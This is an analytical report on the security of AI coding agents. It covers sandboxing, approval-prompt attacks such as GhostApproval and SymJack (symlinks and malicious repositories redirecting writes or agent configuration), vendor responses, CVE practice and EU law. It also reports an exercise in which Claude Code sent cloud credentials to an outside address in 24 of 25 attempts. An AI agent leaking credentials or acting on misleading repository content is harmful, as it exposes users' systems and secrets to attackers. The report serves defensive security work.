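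NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that an agent's sandbox may silently fall back to weaker protection inside a container, where the operating-system features it needs may be missing. By contrast, Codex on a Mac refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen policy, which is less convenient but safer.

Enclosing the agent program in a virtual machine can make a product less reliable. Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork entirely inside a virtual machine, so no program outside had the authority to grant the agent an exception, but any failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent program out and kept only the code that the agent runs inside the virtual machine. It says this had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still limits that code. The change may be riskier than that, since Commey's direct attacks succeeded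 whenever the agent program was unconfined. However, Commey assumed that an attacker already controlled the program.

Customers' security teams also found that their monitoring software couldn't detect activity inside the virtual machine. Cursor rejected virtual machines on the Mac because they start too slowly and use too much memory.

Still, Anthropic has evidence that limits outside the model are necessary. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that asked it, among ordinary setup steps, to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, the model had little basis for treating it as an attack. Anthropic concludes that only restrictions on files and network traffic would have prevented the leak.

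### Why the results are hard to compare

Anthropic's 84 per cent figure measures permission prompts, while Cursor's 40 per cent measures how often agents stop. The two products also started with different rules for asking approval, so the figures don't show that Claude Code has the better sandbox. YoloFS uses a third measure, interactions per task, and Commey uses a fourth, prompts in a fixed list of operations.

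*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reviewed 39 papers, of which five propose ways to isolate agents and six propose finer control over their permissions. None of these 11 papers compares its mechanism with one from the other group on a shared set of attacks, so they don't show whether sandboxes and permission systems stop the same attacks or different ones.

The survey also found that all 11 papers tested their defences on attacks their own researchers had built. One reports that attackers' success rate fell from 74.6 per cent to zero under a strict policy. In another, the defence intercepted every high-risk command in the tests. Neither result shows how the defence would handle someone else's attacks, and none of the 11 tested its defence against the bypasses that ShellSieve had found in real lists of forbidden commands.

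These defences also depend on the policy being free of mistakes. That is doubtful for path rules, because vendors have repeatedly left files off their protected lists.

The survey's search was not exhaustive, so it may have missed some comparisons. Commey's study, published three months later, partly fills the gap by testing an allowlist, a command sandbox and a full broker on the same 74 attacks. But Commey wrote most of those attacks and built the stand-ins for commercial sandboxes, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores. Nobody has tested YoloFS against these attacks, although YoloFS's staging might stop several of the hand-off attacks that defeated the command sandbox.

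## Who is responsible for the fix, the vendor or the user?

Vendors disagree about who is responsible when a user approves a harmful write after seeing a misleading prompt. In the GhostApproval study, agents followed a link in a downloaded repository and wrote to its target, and three of the six vendors fixed the problem. In SymJack, an approved copy command overwrote the agent's configuration. No vendor is on record as accepting the SymJack report as a new flaw, though Anthropic later improved its prompt.

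### How the vendors replied

| Study | Vendor and product | Reply | Fix | CVE listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostApproval | AWS, Amazon Q Developer | Accepted | After 83 days | CVE-2026-12958 |
| GhostApproval | Google, Antigravity | Accepted | After 85 days | Under consideration at publication |
| GhostApproval | Cursor | Accepted | After 98 days | CVE-2026-50549 |
| GhostApproval | Augment | Acknowledged, later called expected behaviour | None after 146 days | None |
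| GhostApproval | Cognition, Windsurf | Acknowledged | None after 128 days | None |
| GhostApproval | Anthropic, Claude Code | Outside the threat model | Anthropic says its warning predated the report | None |
| SymJack | Anthropic, Claude Code | Out of scope | Prompt partly improved, without announcement | None |
| SymJack | Google, Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI | Declined because the user approves the action | None | None |
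| SymJack | Cursor, command-line agent | Duplicate of an earlier report | None listed | None |
| SymJack | OpenAI, Codex CLI | Declined because the user approves the action | None | None |
| SymJack | xAI, Grok Build | No reply recorded | None | None |
| SymJack | GitHub, Copilot CLI | No reply recorded | None | None |

The waiting times come from the dates in Wiz's timeline. They run from the first report to the fix or, if there was no fix, to publication on 8 July 2026. Augment's waiting time starts with a report about reading files. A second report, about writing files, followed two days later.

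Augment's position became firmer after publication. clinesec reports in *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain* that the company told the news outlet SC Media it had reproduced the findings but considered the behaviour expected and would not issue a patch. This is harder to defend than Anthropic's position because Augment showed no prompt, so its users had not approved any particular write.

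Windsurf took 113 days to confirm that it had received the report. It still had not released a fix when clinesec wrote, and it did not respond to the press. On 15 July 2025, Tenable reported a different flaw to Windsurf, which let its agent send information to an attacker's web page without user interaction. Windsurf replied on 18 August that the bug was in a queue, but had not released a fix when Tenable published its advisory (Tenable, 2025).

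The vendors' replies to SymJack may not all still stand. xAI and GitHub had not answered when Adversa AI last updated its list, on 27 May 2026. Anthropic seems to have kept its position, since it gave much the same answer in a case 송 reported in November, in which a researcher complained that Claude Code's VS Code extension hid a link's destination.

The researchers also have interests in this dispute. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz, so Wiz was praising its parent company when it called Google's response constructive. The dates are easier to trust than the praise, since Google or another vendor could publicly correct them.

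### Why hold the user responsible?

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report within a day because it fell outside the product's threat model, the set of attacks the product is meant to resist. The user had confirmed trust in the folder and then approved the edit. Google regarded SymJack as users attacking themselves, since the victim downloads a malicious repository and approves a command on a computer that only they use. OpenAI called the attack theoretical and argued that it crossed no security boundary because the user had approved the copy.

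A good argument supports these replies. Downloaded projects often contain scripts and tests that run with the developer's full access. If Ana downloads and builds a malicious project, its author can take over her account even if she doesn't use an agent. Someone has to judge whether the source deserves trust, and Ana usually has more information than the agent about where the project came from.

Vendors also need a limit on what counts as a vulnerability. Users can approve commands that delete their files or publish their passwords, and a product can't block all of these without blocking legitimate work too. If every harmful command a user approved counted as a vulnerability, security teams would receive many reports they could do nothing about.

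### Why hold the vendor responsible?

The researchers reply that a user can't consent to a write if the prompt hides where it will go. This objection applies to the second of the user's two decisions, approving the edit, but the first is also weaker than it looks.

Users decide once whether to trust a workspace folder, but its contents keep changing. The researcher in 송's article describes an attacker who takes over an engineer's account and puts a link in a shared repository. Colleagues receive the link the next time they synchronise, in a folder they trusted months earlier. Their decision was reasonable at the time, but they get no prompt to reconsider it.

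A user may trust a folder without being ready to build the project in it. They may ask an agent to explain the project or correct its documentation because they don't want to run its code yet. This seems safe partly because the agent is supposed to ask before making risky writes.

The researcher also asked why the program requests approval when an action passes through a link, if trusting a folder covers every link in it. Anthropic reportedly replied that the prompt itself is a sufficient safeguard and that the details it displays are not part of the security control. If 송's second-hand account is accurate, this is the weakest part of Anthropic's case, because users without reliable details have no basis for approving or refusing the action.

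Trusting a folder in Claude Code does not mean accepting everything in it. Digital Matters' *Claude Code Permission Modes* (2026) reports that the program now ignores a project setting that would start it in bypass mode and uses Manual mode instead. Anthropic evidently expects some trusted projects to contain settings that the user would not want.

Adversa AI compares Google's reply with early reactions to ClickFix, an attack in which a web page persuades people to run a harmful command themselves. The security industry initially dismissed ClickFix for much the same reason, and it later became a common method of attack. The comparison shows that an attack can matter even if it needs the victim's cooperation, but not that the software is at fault, since a ClickFix victim's computer may be working exactly as designed.

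On balance, the vendors' argument is convincing when the approval prompt is accurate, but if the prompt names the wrong file, only the vendor can correct it, and can do so with little work.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the prompt names the file that controls logins to Ana's computer and explains what the file does, but Ana clicks Yes without reading the prompt. The vendor has supplied the information that the researchers asked for, so the objection about consent no longer applies. Issuing a CVE would be odd, because there would be no incorrect behaviour to fix.

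Ana is responsible for her decision, but the vendor is responsible for how much damage one careless click can do, because it knows that many people will click Yes. In Anthropic's test with paid participants, most approved a dangerous command even though the prompt displayed it accurately. A vendor with this evidence should not rely on the prompt as its main protection, and it could block writes to login keys by default.

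A build server may run an agent on a proposed code change with nobody present to approve its actions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten*, explains that Claude Code normally prompts the user for approval before using MCP servers defined by a project. It can't show this prompt in non-interactive runs or in sessions started through Anthropic's development kit, so it loads the servers without approval, an exception Anthropic documents.

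Neither side's main argument fits this case well. Nobody approved the specific action, and the person who wrote the proposed change may be the attacker. There is also no approval prompt in which to show the resolved path, so that fix would not help.

An agent that can't ask for permission could refuse to act, but the vendor chose a default that lets it proceed. The vendor can reasonably respond that the team chose to run the agent unattended and could have read the documentation. The team is also responsible for what the agent can access. Adversa AI warns that build servers often hold deployment keys and cloud credentials, so a single malicious proposal could expose more than an attack on one developer's laptop would.

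If the agent updates Ana's shopping list through a link she created, the vendor can make a strong case that she set this up herself. Anthropic's bug-bounty programme rejected SymJack, citing an exclusion for links and command aliases used to bypass permission prompts. Adversa AI reads this exclusion as covering a developer's own shortcuts but not links that an attacker puts in a repository, though it accepts that the text supports either reading.

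The researcher in 송's article later said the programme's public guide contained no such exclusion. The text may have changed between May and November, or the two researchers may have read different documents.

A rule that depends on who made the link would be hard to apply. Git can show that a link is part of a repository, but the agent program can't reliably determine whether Ana or someone else put it there. An attacker could also exploit a link that Ana made for a good reason. If the prompt always names the target, the program doesn't need to determine who made the link. Ana can approve the change to her shopping list and refuse one she doesn't recognise.

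### One vendor, two answers

Anthropic has accepted other reports about links in Claude Code, and these help to show which flaws it considers its responsibility. GCVE's entry for CVE-2026-39861 describes a write outside the workspace that happened without a prompt. According to Rapid7, the worktree flaw, CVE-2026-55607, could be exploited reliably only if the user downloaded a malicious repository and ran Claude Code on it. rulestack (2026), writing on the developer site DEV Community, reports that in versions before 2.1.251, CVE-2026-88968 let a sandboxed program on a Mac make the edit tool change a file elsewhere on the disk.

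Like GhostApproval, the worktree case began with a malicious repository that the user chose to open, but Anthropic still treated the flaw as its own. The difference seems to be that the accepted flaws broke the sandbox, while in the declined reports a user had approved the action. This is an inference from a few cases, since Anthropic has not published such a rule.

If an agent writes outside the workspace without asking, the vendor issues a CVE, but the vendor may treat the same write as the user's responsibility if the agent first asks about the wrong file. The distinction is understandable, because a sandbox is supposed to hold whatever the user or the model does, but it is awkward because the attacker gains the same access in both cases.

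Google also responded differently to similar reports. It fixed Antigravity's misleading dialog after GhostApproval but declined SymJack for Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI. GhostApproval involved the agent's file tool, while SymJack involved a shell command, which is harder to describe accurately. Different teams may also have handled the two reports. Customers therefore can't assume that a vendor that responded well to one report will accept the next.

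### Does a declined report get a CVE?

A report that the vendor declines usually does not get a CVE identifier, at least at first. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers, and many vendors are authorities for their own products. A researcher can take the report to another authority, and the vendor can dispute the resulting entry.

None of the declined reports in the table has its own CVE. An accepted report may have to wait for one. AWS assigned a CVE 27 days after its fix, and Google was still considering one 47 days after its fix.

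Some CVE entries appear with little help from the vendor. Cornelißen describes one for ZCode, an agent from the Chinese company Z.ai that connected to a project's MCP servers without asking. The person who found the flaw wrote the technical description, and the advisory does not show whether later versions fixed it, so administrators can learn of the problem from the entry but not which version is safe.

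A CVE matters because vulnerability scanners compare the software on a company's computers with public records of affected versions. If a flaw has no record, the scan won't find it, and a manager may assume the software is safe. Some companies also set repair deadlines only for recorded vulnerabilities, so a declined report may never reach the person who decides when to update.

### What an unannounced fix conceals

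Adversa AI compared two versions of Claude Code and found that the prompt had improved. An administrator who had read only Anthropic's rejection would have had no reason to prefer the newer version. This matters most to companies that delay updates for testing, since they would prioritize a release that fixed a known security problem.

Without an announcement, the administrator also can't tell how long the company's computers were exposed, or whether anyone should replace login keys that an attacker might have taken. The administrator can't easily tell whether the fix is complete either, and this one was not. Attackers can compare versions just as researchers can, so not announcing a fix probably hides the flaw more from busy administrators than from a determined attacker.

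Vendors have a case for waiting a short time after releasing a fix before they explain it, because many users can update before attackers learn the details. Cornelißen gives two examples. Mistral fixed a command-approval flaw in its Vibe agent on 12 September 2026 and published the advisory about a month later. Anthropic fixed a critical flaw in its Claude Agent SDK for Python on 17 July and published the advisory on 16 October, 91 days later.

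The longer delay is harder to justify because developers build the SDK into their own applications. They often keep such components at a fixed version until they choose to change it, and a security advisory is one of the main reasons to do so. However, probably few applications were affected, since an attacker had to be able to supply the ID of the session that the application resumed.

An advisory can also give users too little information. In October, JetBrains published one for Junie CLI, its command-line agent. It named the fixed version but disclosed little beyond the fact that an untrusted project's MCP configuration could run code. That is enough for users to decide to update, but not enough for them to search for signs of an attack.

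### How far do automatic updates help?

Automatic updates can remove most of the delay between a fix and its installation. AWS told Wiz that the affected part of Amazon Q updates itself unless the customer's network prevents it, and that existing users can trigger the update by reloading their editor. According to GCVE's entry for the Claude Code sandbox flaw, users on the standard automatic updates had already received the fix.

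These arrangements work best on an individual developer's computer. They may not reach a build server that starts each job from a stored image with an old version of the agent, or a company network that blocks downloads. A program may also keep running the old version until someone restarts it.

clinesec advises companies to pin versions, which means fixing the version that everyone uses, and to watch for changes. Pinning protects a team from an update that breaks something, but it also turns off the quickest route for security fixes. With products that release new versions almost daily, it is probably safer to let developers' computers update automatically and to pin only the build servers, with a date for the next review.

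No update mechanism helps if the vendor declines to fix the issue. An Augment user could have installed every release and still had the behaviour that Wiz reported.

### When the product is discontinued

Roo Code, an open-source agent for VS Code, is an example of a tool with nobody left to fix it. Its developers released version 3.54.0 on 15 May 2026 and archived the project the next day. In October, a flaw that a researcher had found in it received the identifier CVE-2026-110202 and a severity of 8.8. Roo Code's approval check interpreted some commands differently from the shell, so it could automatically approve a command that the user had not allowed. According to Cornelißen, the flaw affects every version, but only users who have turned on automatic approval of commands are exposed.

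People can still install and run the Roo Code extension. An administrator who checks only whether each computer has the latest release will approve version 3.54.0, because there will never be a later one. The check should also cover whether anyone still maintains the product.

Cornelißen recommends moving to a maintained agent. Roo Code began as a copy of Cline's code, and Kilo Code was later built from Roo Code. Cline and Kilo Code are still in development, so they may be the easiest replacements. Their shared history with Roo Code is also a reason to check whether they contain the same flaw, since a fix in one copy doesn't automatically reach the others. Li's comparison in November still included Roo Code 3.54.0. Including it was useful to anyone who had kept that agent, but a report to the vendor could no longer lead to a patch.

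### Weaknesses that no CVE will cover

Some dangerous setups involve no faulty product. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had turned off approval for each command because the prompts slowed them down. Their computers held credentials for a company's live databases. During ordinary work, two of their agents deleted tables from those databases.

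The tables were temporary and the developers had meant to delete them, so nobody lost data. The company did not treat the commands as security incidents. But the setup had no way to distinguish a temporary table from an important one, and it remained in place for the next task.

Salomon and colleagues propose that companies record such an arrangement as an "agentic posture vulnerability". It has to meet four conditions:

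- It lasts beyond a single event.
- It applies to tasks that the company expects the agent to do.
- It lets the agent cause a serious effect.
- That effect goes beyond what the agent may do, lacks a required check, or would leave too little evidence for anyone to trace it.

The company records who owns the risk and what change would remove it, and closes the record only after confirming by test that the damage is no longer possible. If the company accepts the risk instead, it records who accepted it and when they will review the decision. This record is more useful than an alert about one command, because a different command could cause the same damage.

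Under this argument, vendors are still responsible for defects in their products. The paper states that such defects should still receive CVEs and patches, and it gives an early Claude Code flaw, CVE-2025-55284, as an example. The flaw came from Claude Code's default list of allowed commands, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.4. If a user had written an equally permissive list, the product would have had no defect to fix. Responsibility for a setting can therefore depend on whether the vendor made it the default or the user chose it.

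A misleading prompt is a defect, because the vendor can correct it for everyone in a new version. If the vendor declines, a company can still use this kind of record to track its own exposure. The paper does not show that the method works. Its example comes from confidential records, it offers its predictions as hypotheses for others to test, and its authors work for a company that sells security technology for coding agents.

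### What an organisation can do before a patch exists

An organisation first needs a list of the agents its developers use, including extensions they installed themselves. clinesec suggests treating this list like a list of software dependencies and asking each vendor how it handles reports and how quickly it issues patches. The answers also help show which vendors are likely to decline a report about prompts.

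The measures in the table work without a new version of the agent. Adversa AI recommends the second to fifth, Wiz's product includes detection of the third and fifth kinds, and the sixth comes from the researcher in 송's article.

| Measure | What it helps against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine without personal files | Writes to login keys and shell settings | Project files that the user later runs outside it |
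| Keep production secrets off servers that build untrusted changes | Theft of those secrets during an automated run | Damage to the build itself |
| Scan repositories for links to sensitive files | Links that arrive with a repository | Links that a command creates later |
| Use central settings to turn off MCP servers defined by projects | The last step of SymJack | Writes to other sensitive files |
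| Send an alert when an agent changes login keys or its own configuration | Attacks that nobody would otherwise notice | The write itself, which has already happened |
| Resolve a path with `realpath` before approving it | A prompt that hides a link's target | A link that changes afterwards, and users who skip the check |

The first two measures deserve priority because they limit the damage regardless of what the prompt displays or whether anyone reads it. The manual check at the bottom is accurate and free, but it is realistic only for an occasional unfamiliar request, because a developer who sees 50 prompts in a session won't open a terminal to check each one.

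Windows gives some protection by default. According to Adversa AI, a downloaded repository can create its symbolic links there only if the user has turned on Developer Mode or works with administrator rights. Companies could leave Developer Mode off where developers don't need it, though many will have turned it on for other reasons.

Adversa AI also advises companies to treat any computer that has run an agent on an untrusted repository as possibly compromised, and to replace the keys it could reach. Developers open unfamiliar projects all the time, so following this advice literally would mean replacing keys constantly. A company could reasonably start with computers that had both an affected version and a repository containing a link to a sensitive file. It should widen the search if those computers show signs of an attack.

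### What European law requires

Two European Union laws limit how far a vendor can pass responsibility to the user. The first, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847), covers software sold or otherwise supplied commercially in the EU, which should include a coding agent that people install on their computers. Free open-source software is outside the main rules if nobody supplies it commercially, but that exception probably doesn't cover an open-source agent that a company offers to support its paid models.

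Under the Cyber Resilience Act as adopted, reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most other duties from 11 December 2027. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the AI Act concerned a separate law. Companies should still check the current text of the Cyber Resilience Act for later amendments before relying on these dates.

Under the reporting duties, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month. These duties also cover products that were already on the market.

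A researcher's demonstration does not trigger the duty to report an exploited vulnerability, because the law requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability. There was no such evidence for GhostApproval when Wiz published it. A vendor that declines a similar report today therefore does not have to report the vulnerability under that rule unless evidence of a real attack emerges.

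The duties that begin in December 2027 are more relevant to this dispute. Manufacturers will have to deal with vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Once an update is available, they will also have to publish information about the vulnerability it fixes, though they may delay this for good reason. They would then find it difficult to justify keeping a fix unannounced for long.

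The law defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for attacks outside the vendor's threat model. A vendor could still argue that a misleading prompt is not a weakness in the product, and authorities have not yet applied the law's duties to such a case. Roo Code's last release came too early for most of these duties, which generally cover products released before the 2027 date only if someone substantially modifies them after it.

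The second law is the Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for damage from defective software without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there may have to wait for the national law before using the new rules against a private company.

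The directive covers only some of the harm that coding agents can cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. If a defect in the agent destroyed Ana's private recipe collection, she might have a claim. If an attacker stole a company's source code, the company could not claim under the directive and would have to rely on its contract or other law.

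If a claim does qualify, the vendor can't exclude its liability by contract, so Ana wouldn't waive her rights by accepting a trust dialog. A court could still reduce or refuse compensation if her own fault contributed to the damage. It would also consider how the vendor presented the product and what use the vendor could reasonably foresee. Ana's claim would be weaker if she ignored an accurate prompt and stronger if the prompt named the wrong file.
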